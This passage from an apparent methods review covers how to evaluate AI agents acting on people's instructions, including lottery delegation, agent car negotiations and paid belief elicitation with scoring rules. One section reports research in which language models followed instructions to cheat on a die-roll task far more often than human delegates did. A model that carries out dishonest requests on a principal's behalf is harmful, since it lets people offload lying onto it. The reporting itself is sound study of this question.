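That makes the 56% weaker evidence against people's judgment. Someone who always sent the agent with past choices would have been right in 46 out of every 74 cases without a tie, or 62%. With roughly 196 such participants, the margin of error around 56% is about seven points, so the data don't rule out that people did as well as this rule, but they also don't show that people knew anything useful. To find out, an evaluator would need to score each agent on many more decisions per person.

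Ellis and Huang also paid participants 25 cents for each correct guess of how many choices an agent had matched. Most participants (82%) had picked the agent they thought was at least as good as the other. But those who picked the agent with the written instruction wrongly believed, on average, that it was more accurate. Those who picked the agent with past choices were right on average that it was more accurate, but greatly overestimated the difference. Participants guessed after picking an agent, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify the pick.

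### The rule against deception

Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their own choices would be used to grade the agents. Whether this was fair depends on how one interprets experimental economists' rule against deception.

Experimental economists may not lie to participants, and some journals in the field reject studies that break this rule. The rule protects other researchers as well as participants, because a participant who discovers that one experimenter lied about the money may doubt the next one. This is a particular concern on sites such as Prolific, where the same people take part in many studies.

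Most experimental economists distinguish between saying something false and leaving something out. Ellis and Huang could tell participants the truth about payment without revealing the purpose of the comparison. If the draw picked one of a participant's own choices, she received the lottery she had chosen, so knowing about the grading would not have changed which choice was best for her.

Some omissions are harder to defend. If an evaluator lets a traveler think the agent will see only her instruction, when it will also read her past bookings, she might spend ten minutes describing habits the bookings already show. A reasonable test of an omission is whether a participant who later learned the whole design could point to a broken promise, or to something she would have done differently for her own benefit.

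AI experiments can tempt evaluators to break the rule in several ways. An evaluator might have a person secretly play the agent, or use prewritten choices because the real system is unreliable. They might replace a promised flight with a gift card because the booking is inconvenient. Changing models can also break a promise. Ellis and Huang had told participants that Claude would determine their payment, so they had to pay according to Claude's choices. They could still submit the same instructions to another model afterwards for research.

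### Negotiating from people's instructions

In a negotiation, unlike a lottery, the other side responds to what an agent does. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at any price in between gave the two sides $4,000 of surplus to divide.

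Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's agent. Unlike Ellis and Huang, the experimenters showed participants examples of good and bad instructions. Participants could also run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was their two agents' average surplus divided by 1,000. A price $400 better in one role therefore added 20 cents to the bonus, and an even split of the surplus in both roles earned $2.

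These are induced values. Everyone had the same goal and the same information about the car, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. If the instructions didn't matter either, the outcomes would vary only because a language model can respond differently to the same text. To test this, the experimenters had each agent negotiate with many others. In such a design, one can write the seller's surplus when buyer's agent $i$ meets seller's agent $j$ as

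$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + s_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $b_i$ and $s_j$ are the effects of the two sets of instructions, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains, including the model's randomness. According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, the identities of the two authors accounted for about 73% of the variation. (eLLMo sells simulated customers and has an interest in showing that instructions matter.) In their own slides, Imas and colleagues report that a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%.

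The researchers use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goals. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, such as personality and demographics, explained only about 17% of the variation between them. Ability could explain some of the rest, but so could lucky phrasing. Each person wrote only one set of instructions per role, so the writer's effect can't be separated from the effect of that particular text. Collecting several texts from each person would help, as would checking whether people whose buying instructions did well also wrote good selling instructions.

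Other participants negotiated over the same car directly with one another, for a bonus that also depended on surplus. *Agentic Interactions* reports that the agents' outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than people's, even though the agents shared a model. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher, which makes the standard deviation about 8% higher. It also reports that people split the surplus evenly in about 35% of their deals and agents in only about 14%.

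The drop in even splits does not necessarily mean the agents served their principals badly. The experimenters assigned everyone the goal of earning surplus, but a person facing another person may also want to be fair or avoid an argument. Smith's dominance condition, which requires money to outweigh other motives, then fails. An agent that pushes for more than an even split may be pursuing the assigned goal more faithfully than a person would, but it may also be doing something its principal would be embarrassed to do in person.

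Some characteristics had opposite effects when people negotiated themselves and when agents negotiated for them. eLLMo reports that women who sold the car themselves did worse than men, while women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so the difference must have come from the wording of those instructions. An evaluator therefore can't judge how well someone will do with an agent by watching them negotiate without one.

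*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a larger contest, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that ran on participants' own prompts. According to MIT Sloan, participants first practiced by having their agents negotiate over a used lamp, and agents that were "cold or ruthless" tended to do worse. But participants chose their agents' style, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. A cleaner test would add a request for warmth to half the copies of each instruction and leave the rest unchanged.

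### The form of the instruction

People may also ask for different things depending on how they can give the instruction. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that rewards lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

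In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a program to report them, in one of three ways. The second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the three program groups report for themselves if they preferred, and about half did. The second experiment's results, which count only the people who used the program, were similar to the first's.

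| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people find it easier to ask for cheating when they don't have to say how to do it. A person who writes "if 2, report 6" has plainly told the program to lie, but one who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result.

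The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. The dial had seven settings and only the setting at one end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. Some of those who left it near the middle may have been undecided. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported for the rolls instead of counting honest people, and when they relabeled the dial.

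The gap between 95% and 15% complicates grading, because a program that faithfully followed the dial would do well if judged by the instruction but badly if judged by what people report when they do the task themselves. Similarly, travelers using an AI travel agent with a slider from "save money" to "travel in comfort" might request things they would never put in writing, such as a better seat at their employer's expense. Evaluators should test an agent with the controls it will have in use.

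To follow the rule against deception, Köbis and colleagues built simple programs that did what the instructions described. The version that learned from examples, for instance, adjusted its reports based on how earlier participants had reported their own rolls.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote free-form instructions for both a human and a machine delegate. The paper reports that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for humans and those meant for machines. When told to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and three other models 98%. Human delegates complied only about 25% to 40% of the time in this experiment and a similar one on tax evasion, although they earned more by complying. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

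### Separating the person, the instruction and the model

A good result in any of these experiments could come from a principal whose tastes are easy to predict, a well-written instruction or a capable model. Evaluators can separate these causes by running every instruction with every model. This takes little extra work because an instruction is text that evaluators can reuse without bringing its author back.

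Suppose an evaluator runs short and detailed instructions for the flight agent on an old model and a new one, with these invented match rates:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 68% | 71% |
| Detailed instruction | 69% | 78% |

The new model adds three points with the short instruction and nine with the detailed one. The extra detail adds one point with the old model and seven with the new. An evaluator who tested only the old model would conclude that writing more is a waste of time. Economists and statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

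$$(78 - 71) - (69 - 68) = 6 \text{ points}.$$

Köbis and colleagues gave some human delegates instructions written for machines, and some machines instructions written for humans, without telling the delegates whom the instructions were meant for. The machines still complied with requests to cheat much more often than the humans did, so differences in wording can't explain their higher compliance.

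Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude and got similar overall results. GPT matched 71% of choices when it followed instructions it had written itself, no better than when it followed people's own text. It matched 74% when it followed Claude's instructions, so it could evidently use good instructions but was worse than Claude at writing them.

The two models also treated conflicting information differently. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the past choices and the written instruction, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instruction 67% of the time and GPT 49%. They think the companies' training methods may explain this difference, but they did not test that. A traveler who writes "always the cheapest" but has never booked the cheapest flight could get a different flight depending on the model.

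Experiments have given different results on whether the instruction or the model matters more. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference in the car negotiations. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each of its book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more. This fits its earlier employee market, where instructions had mattered little. These results need not conflict, because how much of the variation a factor explains depends on how much the experimenters let it vary. Participants in the car experiment each wrote a whole strategy, and those strategies could differ widely. If everyone had written "get a good price", the instructions would have explained almost none of the variation.

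*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) shows how much these shares can change. It paired 15 agents in 1,049 games in which one agent held something and another asked for it. The holder's identity explained about half the variation in what was transferred, and the asker's identity explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the shares were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the request made no meaningful difference, though the experiment varied only one clause of the prompt. Evaluators should therefore accompany any share of variation with the effect, in dollars or points, of a particular change, such as replacing one named model with another. They should also test negotiating agents against several opponents.

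Researchers can also isolate the instruction's effect by writing all the versions themselves. In *AI as an Agent*, Hua and Innes (2025) registered an experiment in which ChatGPT 5 decides on behalf of one of two people. They will vary how much the prompt asks it to favor that person over the other, and plan to collect 20 to 60 responses per version. This measures how the model reacts to a given instruction, but not which instruction a real principal would write.

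Reusing old instructions with a new model can also understate how well it would do, because people write for the agent they expect. Ellis and Huang's participants knew they were instructing Claude, and the car sellers could revise their text until it worked well in practice negotiations. A new model may do worse with these instructions than with ones written for it. To measure what travelers would gain from an upgrade, an evaluator should randomly assign them to the old or new model before they write anything. Rerunning the old instructions is enough if a company plans to replace the model without asking its customers to rewrite them.

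The evaluator can measure how much of an instruction's benefit is specific to the traveler who wrote it by giving the agent a stranger's instruction and comparing the agent's choices with the traveler's own. Suppose the agent matches 71% of her choices with her own instruction, 69% with a randomly chosen stranger's, and 65% with none. Four of the six points of improvement then come from things that almost any traveler would write, and two come from what is particular to her. The evaluator can run this comparison after the experiment, since only the versions that participants were promised have to count for payment.

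## Paying people for accurate beliefs about the agent

After a traveler has written her instruction and chosen her own itineraries, the evaluator can ask her, "How likely is the agent to pick what you would pick?" To pay her for accuracy, the evaluator draws one pair of itineraries at random and checks whether the agent's choice matched hers. Let $p$ be the probability she privately assigns to a match and $q$ the probability she reports.

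One natural-looking payment rule rewards people for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose she reports a probability $q$ that the choices match, and receives $10q$ dollars if they do and $10(1-q)$ dollars if they don't. If she thinks a match is 70% likely, reporting 70% earns her $5.80 on average, while reporting 100% earns her $7. Anyone who thinks a match is more likely than not earns the most on average by claiming to be certain.

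### The quadratic scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if truth pays best on average. The best-known proper rule is the quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 as a way to judge weather forecasts. A version with a maximum of $10 pays

$$10\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] \text{ if the choices match}, \qquad 10\left[1-q^2\right] \text{ if they do not.}$$

The amount she loses is the square of the distance between her report and what happened, where a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. On average she expects to earn $10\,G(q)$, where

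$$G(q) = 1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when $q = p$. A false report lowers her expected payment by $(q-p)^2$ times the maximum payment. If she is off by ten percentage points, she loses 1% of the $10 maximum, or 10 cents, on average.

This argument assumes she cares only about average pay. A cautious person also cares about the difference between the two possible payments. If she believes 70% and reports it, she gets $9.10 after a match and $5.10 after a mismatch. If she reports 65%, she gets about $8.78 after a match and about $5.78 after a mismatch. Her average falls by only 2.5 cents, but the gap between the payments shrinks from $4 to $3.

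To see how far she will go, let $u$ be the value she puts on money, with $u$ concave, so that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Let $x_1$ be her payment after a match and $x_0$ her payment after a mismatch. Setting the derivative of $p\,u(x_1) + (1-p)\,u(x_0)$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{u'(x_1)}{u'(x_0)}.$$

If $u$ is a straight line, the last fraction is 1 and she reports the truth. If $u$ is concave and she reports more than one half, a match pays more than a mismatch. An extra dollar is then worth less to her after a match, so the fraction is below 1 and she reports lower odds than she believes. The reverse holds for beliefs below one half, so her report always lies between her belief and 50%.

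With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, someone who believes 70% reports about 65%, and someone who believes 90% reports about 83%. That is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether people expect too much of an agent. If the agent's true match rate is 60% and everyone believes it is 90%, cautious participants will appear to overestimate it by 23 points instead of 30.

### Paying in chances of a prize

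Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, which a journal published in 2013, remove this distortion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Their binarized scoring rule works as follows:

1. The traveler reports $q$.
2. The evaluator looks up whether the agent matched her and calculates the squared error, $(1-q)^2$ after a match or $q^2$ after a mismatch.
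3. A computer draws a number $K$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. She wins the prize if her squared error is below $K$, and otherwise gets nothing.

Since $K$ exceeds a squared error of, say, 0.09 with probability 0.91, her chance of winning is one minus the squared error. Before she knows whether the agent matched her, it is therefore $G(q)$, the same formula as before. With a $10 prize, her expected utility is

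$$G(q)\,u(10) + \left(1-G(q)\right)u(0) = u(0) + G(q)\left[u(10)-u(0)\right].$$

The term in square brackets is positive and doesn't depend on her report. So whatever her attitude to risk, she does best by maximizing $G(q)$, which means reporting $q = p$.

If she believes a match is 70% likely, her chances are as follows.

| Report | Chance of the prize if they match | Chance if they don't | Overall chance |
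|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting her true belief gives her the best chance of winning the $10 prize, but only by a small margin. Reporting 80% or 60% instead lowers that chance by one percentage point, which costs her 10 cents on average. Even an uninformative report of 50% costs her only 40 cents on average. If the belief question is one of 20 and the evaluator draws one at random for payment, those costs fall to half a cent and two cents.

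Unlike the random draw of one decision, the rule also requires participants to combine probabilities. If a participant who believes the probability is 70% reports 60% instead, her chance of winning falls by 7 points in one case and rises by 13 in the other. To see that this is a bad trade, she has to weight the two changes by 0.7 and 0.3 and add them. Evidence that few people reduce compound lotteries in this way supported random problem selection, but it is a concern for this rule.

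Hossain and Okui compared the binarized rule with the quadratic rule in an experiment with 153 students in Japan. The students knew how many of an urn's 100 balls were of each color and reported the chance of drawing a particular color. Each student answered once under each rule, for money. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule (p = 0.044). Hossain and Okui overstate the improvement as 8 points because they took the square root of the difference between the two squared errors. As the theory predicts, more cautious students reported numbers closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh closely repeated the experiment and found that these results held up.

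### What happens when people see the incentives

People may still misreport often under the binarized rule, even though it beats the quadratic rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, measured how often they do by using a question with a known answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a computer would select a red or blue urn, and gave them the chance of red, such as eight in ten. The students then reported the chance of red under the binarized rule, with a prize of $8. They only had to repeat the number on the screen, and the researchers counted any other answer as false.

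All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned. One group of 60 got a description of the rule, saw on screen how each possible report would change their chances, and received feedback after every round. Another group of 60 learned nothing more about the rule. Other groups got either the full details plus a calculator for combining the two chances, or a short verbal description without numbers.

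| Information about the rule | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of which moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

Full details nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and the average false report in that group was 17 percentage points from the truth. One student explained that staying near 50-50 gave a 75% chance of winning the $8 whichever urn the computer had selected. That is correct, but when the chance of red is 80%, a truthful report gives an 84% chance.

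Another group started without details of the rule but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The students seem to have learned to misreport as they found out how the rule worked.

The students' attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports, so caution of the kind that spoils the quadratic rule is probably not the cause. The calculator helped, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances. Others may have understood the trade and still liked having similar chances either way. It was a cheap preference to indulge. Each guess had a 1 in 15 chance of counting, so a ten-point misreport cost an average of

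$$\frac{0.01 \times \$8}{15} \approx 0.5 \text{ cents}.$$

The older quadratic rule was no better at encouraging truthful reports. When Danz and colleagues tested it, 39.2% of reports were false when participants were given details of the incentives, and 25.6% were false when they were not. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed that reports were pulled towards the center. Their reanalysis checks the calculations but doesn't test whether other people would behave the same way.

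Forming a belief about an AI agent takes more thought than repeating a number from a screen. But details also pushed the students' answers towards 50%, though less strongly, when they had to update their estimates after seeing balls from the selected urn. The effect can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. In an online experiment, Danz and colleagues asked 142 students how likely they were to have come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Without details, men's estimates were 15 points higher than those of women who performed equally well (p = 0.005). With details, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.523). An evaluator comparing novices' and experts' beliefs about an agent could miss a real difference in the same way.

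### Two tests for a payment rule

A proof that a payment rule is incentive compatible shows that people would report their beliefs truthfully if they wanted what the theory assumes and could work out how to get it. Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should also be incentive compatible in behavior, and propose two tests for this.

The first test is the comparison above. If the incentives encourage honesty, people who know more about them should report the truth more often, but under the binarized rule they do not.

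The second test drops the belief question and has people choose directly among the incentives. Danz and colleagues showed 162 participants 11 pairs of lottery tickets, such as a red ticket with a 36% chance of $8 and a blue ticket with a 96% chance. They announced a 20% or 30% chance that the red ticket would count. Each pair corresponds to a possible report, so the theory predicts that everyone will choose the pair that matches the announced chance. Most people chose a different pair. When the announced chance was 20%, half of the participants chose a pair closer to the one whose tickets have equal chances, and a fifth chose a pair further from it, so at most 30% picked the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

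This second test is rather severe, because experimenters who ask for beliefs usually say that truth pays best, and nobody told these participants which pair was best. But it shows how little effect the incentives have without that statement. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, later reviewed many such tests and divided them into direct tests and indirect tests, which study behavior within a mechanism.

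An evaluator can tell participants only that truthful reports give them the best chance of winning. This statement is true, and it produced the most accurate reports. The full formula can be available on request afterwards. Of the 60 students who got no details, only one asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that work better when people can't see them. There is also a small fairness concern, because a participant who would have liked a guaranteed 75% chance could say afterwards that she would have answered differently had she known about it.

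The verbal description is a reasonable compromise. Participants learn that the computer will draw two random numbers. If the event happens, they win if their report is higher than the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, they win if their report is lower than the larger one. This gives the same chance of winning as the squared-error version, because a report of $q$ fails to beat the smaller of two random numbers with probability $(1-q)^2$. The rate of false reports with this description was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no details.

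If a sentence of advice provides most of the benefit, payment may be unnecessary. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) compared the binarized rule and another paid method with simply asking. The paid methods took significantly more mental effort, and according to the research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, their theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. But Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people reported more accurate beliefs when they were paid. As with other questions, payment probably helps most when the answer takes some working out.

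### Simpler bonuses

An evaluator can also pay a bonus that needs no formula. The simplest way is to ask participants which of two outcomes will happen and pay those who are right. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) did this in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, where they asked 900 people whether to count on a forecaster's next prediction. Everyone can understand this rule, but it reveals only whether someone's belief is above or below 50%. A traveler who is 55% sure of the agent gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure.

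For more detail, the evaluator can ask about a number, such as how many of ten choices the agent will match. The traveler's belief is then a whole set of probabilities, and different bonuses reward different features of it. Suppose she thinks the agent has either understood her perfectly or missed something important, and gives these probabilities:

| Matches out of ten | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
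|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her probability | 5% | 15% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 28% |

Her best answer depends on what the evaluator pays for.

| Bonus | Her best answer | Feature of her belief |
|---|---|---|
| A prize for the exact number | 10 | Mode, the single likeliest number |
| A prize for coming within one match of the truth | 6 | Middle of the likeliest interval of that width |
| A chance of a prize that falls with the size of the error | 7 | Median, with half the probability on either side |
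| A chance of a prize that falls with the squared error | 7.4 | Mean, or average |

With the exact-guess bonus, an answer of 10 earns the bonus 28% of the time, and no other answer earns it more than 20% of the time. With the bonus for coming within one match (ten percentage points of the true match rate), an answer of 6 covers 5, 6 and 7 and earns the bonus 52% of the time, while an answer of 9 covers 8, 9 and 10 and earns it 43% of the time. The last two bonuses are versions of the binarized rule, which Hossain and Okui designed to work with different measures of error.

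These differences matter when the evaluator compares people's guesses with the truth. If the agent matches 7.4 choices on average, this traveler's expectations are exactly right. But an exact-guess bonus would make her look far too confident in the agent, and a bonus for coming within one would make her look too pessimistic. The answers are much closer when a belief has a single peak and is roughly symmetric, which is likely for an agent that people know well. Ellis and Huang used an exact-guess bonus, paying 25 cents for a correct guess.

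Asking about one decision drawn at random avoids the choice between mode, median and mean. If the traveler expects 7.4 matches out of ten, her probability that the agent matched her on a randomly drawn decision is 74%, so a single probability gives the mean of her belief. Healy recommends this kind of question in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, an online guide, because a single probability is much simpler than a whole distribution. He adds that people's answers to the two kinds of question are inconsistent under probability theory, so an evaluator should use the same kind throughout.

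Some evidence favors simple bonuses. The experiment on adding numbers repeated a well-known 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, who paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank. Men were more confident than women on that coarse question, as they were under the binarized rule when students didn't see its details. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only for as much precision as the study needs. If a company will turn on automatic booking only for customers who expect a match rate above 80%, the evaluator can ask whether they expect that, without finding out whether they believe 83% or 86%.

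### When the participant has a stake in the answer

Everything so far assumes that participants are paid only for their answer to the belief question, but they often have other money at stake. Suppose a traveler wins $10 if the agent she picked does better than a rival, and the evaluator also asks how likely that is, using the binarized rule with another $10 prize. If she is cautious, she can do what economists call hedging, which here means reporting a low probability to improve her chance of the second prize if she misses the first.

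The distortion can be severe. Suppose she values total winnings of $M$ dollars at $\sqrt{M}$ and thinks her agent is 70% likely to win. The belief prize adds $a = \sqrt{20}-\sqrt{10} \approx 1.31$ to her utility if her agent has won and $b = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ if it hasn't. Her best report is

$$q = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b} = \frac{0.7 \times 1.31}{0.7 \times 1.31 + 0.3 \times 3.16} \approx 0.49.$$

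She has bet on an agent that she believes in and then reports that it will probably lose. Paying in chances of a prize does not prevent this, because the prize is no longer worth the same to her in both cases. (The example exaggerates what most people would do, since it ignores any money they have outside the experiment.)

An evaluator can prevent hedging by randomly choosing whether to pay a participant for her choice or her stated belief, so that when she is paid for her belief, none of her other earnings depend on the agent. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested such a design in *Belief elicitation in experiments: is there a hedging problem?* They found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity to hedge was very prominent, in which case many people took it. Asking people to bet on an agent and then immediately asking about its chances of success makes that opportunity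 prominent.

A draw can't remove stakes from outside the experiment. An employee of the company that built the agent may gain from its success whatever the evaluator pays. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover a belief if the person has a stake of unknown value in the event.

Participants may also be able to make their predictions come true by following their written instructions when they choose for themselves. The evaluator should therefore ask for the prediction after a participant's own choices are final and before she sees the agent's choices.

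### Does asking change what people do next?

Estimating an agent's reliability may change how someone thinks about using it, even if they aren't trying to win a bonus. In *The Effects of (Incentivized) Belief Elicitation in Public Goods Experiments*, Gächter and Renner (2010) looked for such effects in games where people decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits their whole group. People who were paid for accurate predictions of others' contributions tended to contribute more than people who made no predictions. It is unclear whether this carries over to AI agents, but making a prediction could plausibly make people more or less willing to delegate. It might remind a traveler of the agent's mistakes, or commit her to the confidence she has just expressed.

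Asking participants for their beliefs after they decide whether to delegate keeps the question from affecting the decision, but it may distort the beliefs they report, as may have happened in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Neither order protects both measures. The evaluator can ask half the participants before the decision and half after it, then compare the two groups. If the delegation decision is the main result, a third group that never states a belief provides a cleaner baseline.

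### Learning from an AI's recommendations

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid put much of this advice into practice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its recommendations.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to have been over 21 when the photograph was taken. Participants then received a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The assistant was an image model from 2018, so the study is about how people use a recommendation, not what current AI can do.

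Kovach and colleagues used the binarized rule with a $6 prize and drew one of each participant's 320 reports for payment. Citing Danz and colleagues, they told participants only that truthful reports would maximize their chance of the bonus, and offered the details after the experiment. Initial reports showed little sign of a pull to the center, since those between 46% and 50% were rarer than those in any other range of that width. But every participant got the same limited information about the rule, so the experiment can't show that withholding the details prevented such a pull.

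Misreporting a single answer by ten points cost participants an average of $0.06/320, or about a fiftieth of a cent. They spent a median of four seconds on their first report.

In 79% of cases they left their answer unchanged after the recommendation. How far they moved depended on where they had started:

- When people were already at least 90% sure and the AI agreed, they moved by less than one point on average.
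- When they had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.
- When they were between 40% and 50% and the AI said "over", they moved up by only about eight points.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, would have them do nearly the opposite. The AI said "over" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so its recommendation multiplies the odds by 2.75. Someone at 2.5% should rise to about 7%, and someone at 45% should rise to about 69%. (This assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own, which is unlikely to be exactly true of two judgments based on the same photograph.)

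Large moves away from extreme initial reports may still have been wise, because those reports were overconfident. Under the binarized rule, someone who always answers 50% has a 75% chance of winning. The median participant's mean squared error on the initial reports was 0.267, which gives a 73% chance of winning. At least half of the participants would therefore have done better on those reports by ignoring the photographs and always answering 50%.

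The AI correctly judged whether a person was over or under 21 for 76% of the faces. Participants did so 62% of the time at first and 66% after hearing the AI's recommendation. A participant who ignored the photographs and reported 73% whenever the AI said "over" and 20% whenever it said "under" would have had an 82% chance of winning the prize.

Half the participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most humans. This barely changed how they revised their answers. When asked at the end to estimate the AI's accuracy, they said 68% on average, while those who had received no information said 67%. Unlike the other reports, this estimate could not win them anything. A bonus for coming within a few points of the truth might have prompted more of them to recall the figure.

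Stating a first answer may have kept people from moving further toward the recommendation. Someone who has just entered 45% might stay near it to seem consistent, or because leaving the slider alone takes no effort. Kovach and colleagues needed both reports to measure how far each person moved. An evaluator who wants to know what people believe after an agent's advice could have some participants report only once, after the recommendation, and check whether their answers are closer to it than those of participants who report twice.

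## What people believe about AI delegates when accuracy is paid

A traveler predicting what an AI agent will book usually knows more about travelers than about the agent. She may project human choices onto it, guessing that it will pick what most people would pick or what she would pick herself. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measures how much people rely on each guess when accurate predictions earn them money.

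### Predicting what GPT-4o would choose

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 Americans through Prolific. Participants first made nine choices for themselves, all paid in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a busy human user in those nine problems and one new one. They read the exact instructions the chatbot had received but didn't learn that it was GPT-4o. Each prediction within 10% of the AI's average earned them 10 cents.

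The average results for seven of the nine problems were as follows.

| Decision | People chose | People predicted the AI would choose | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
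| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens given when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues express this as relative prediction accuracy. Let $\bar X$ be people's average choice, $\bar P$ their average prediction and $\bar Y$ the AI's average choice. The measure is

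$$1 - \frac{|\bar P - \bar Y|}{|\bar P - \bar Y| + |\bar P - \bar X|}.$$

The measure equals 1 if the average prediction matches the AI's choice and 0 if it matches people's own choice. For the delayed payment, the average prediction was 107.4 tokens from the AI's answer and 18.2 from people's, which gives $1 - 107.4/125.6 \approx 0.15$. Across the nine problems, the measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), specified this formula and a rule for dropping problems where people and the AI chose almost alike. No problem met that rule.

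Even these low scores may overstate what people knew about the AI. The formula uses absolute distances, so a step away from the AI's choice scores the same as an equal step towards it. In the first row of the table, the score is 0.15 even though people expected the AI to bet more than they themselves bet and it actually bet far less.

### Projecting one's own tastes

He and colleagues also checked whether each person's predictions followed her own choices. For each problem $j$ they fitted the line

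$$P_{ij} = \alpha_j + \rho_j X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is person $i$'s prediction and $X_{ij}$ is her own choice, measured from the group's average. Everyone was predicting the same AI average, so a participant's own taste had no bearing on the right answer. But the slope $\rho_j$ was positive in every problem, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Someone who gave a stranger ten tokens more than another participant did predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more.

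Participants seem to have expected the AI to share their own generosity. In the tenth problem, they predicted how much of 200 tokens the AI would give away. They had not made this choice themselves, which makes it less likely that they were repeating answers they remembered. Their giving in the other problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained less than 4%.

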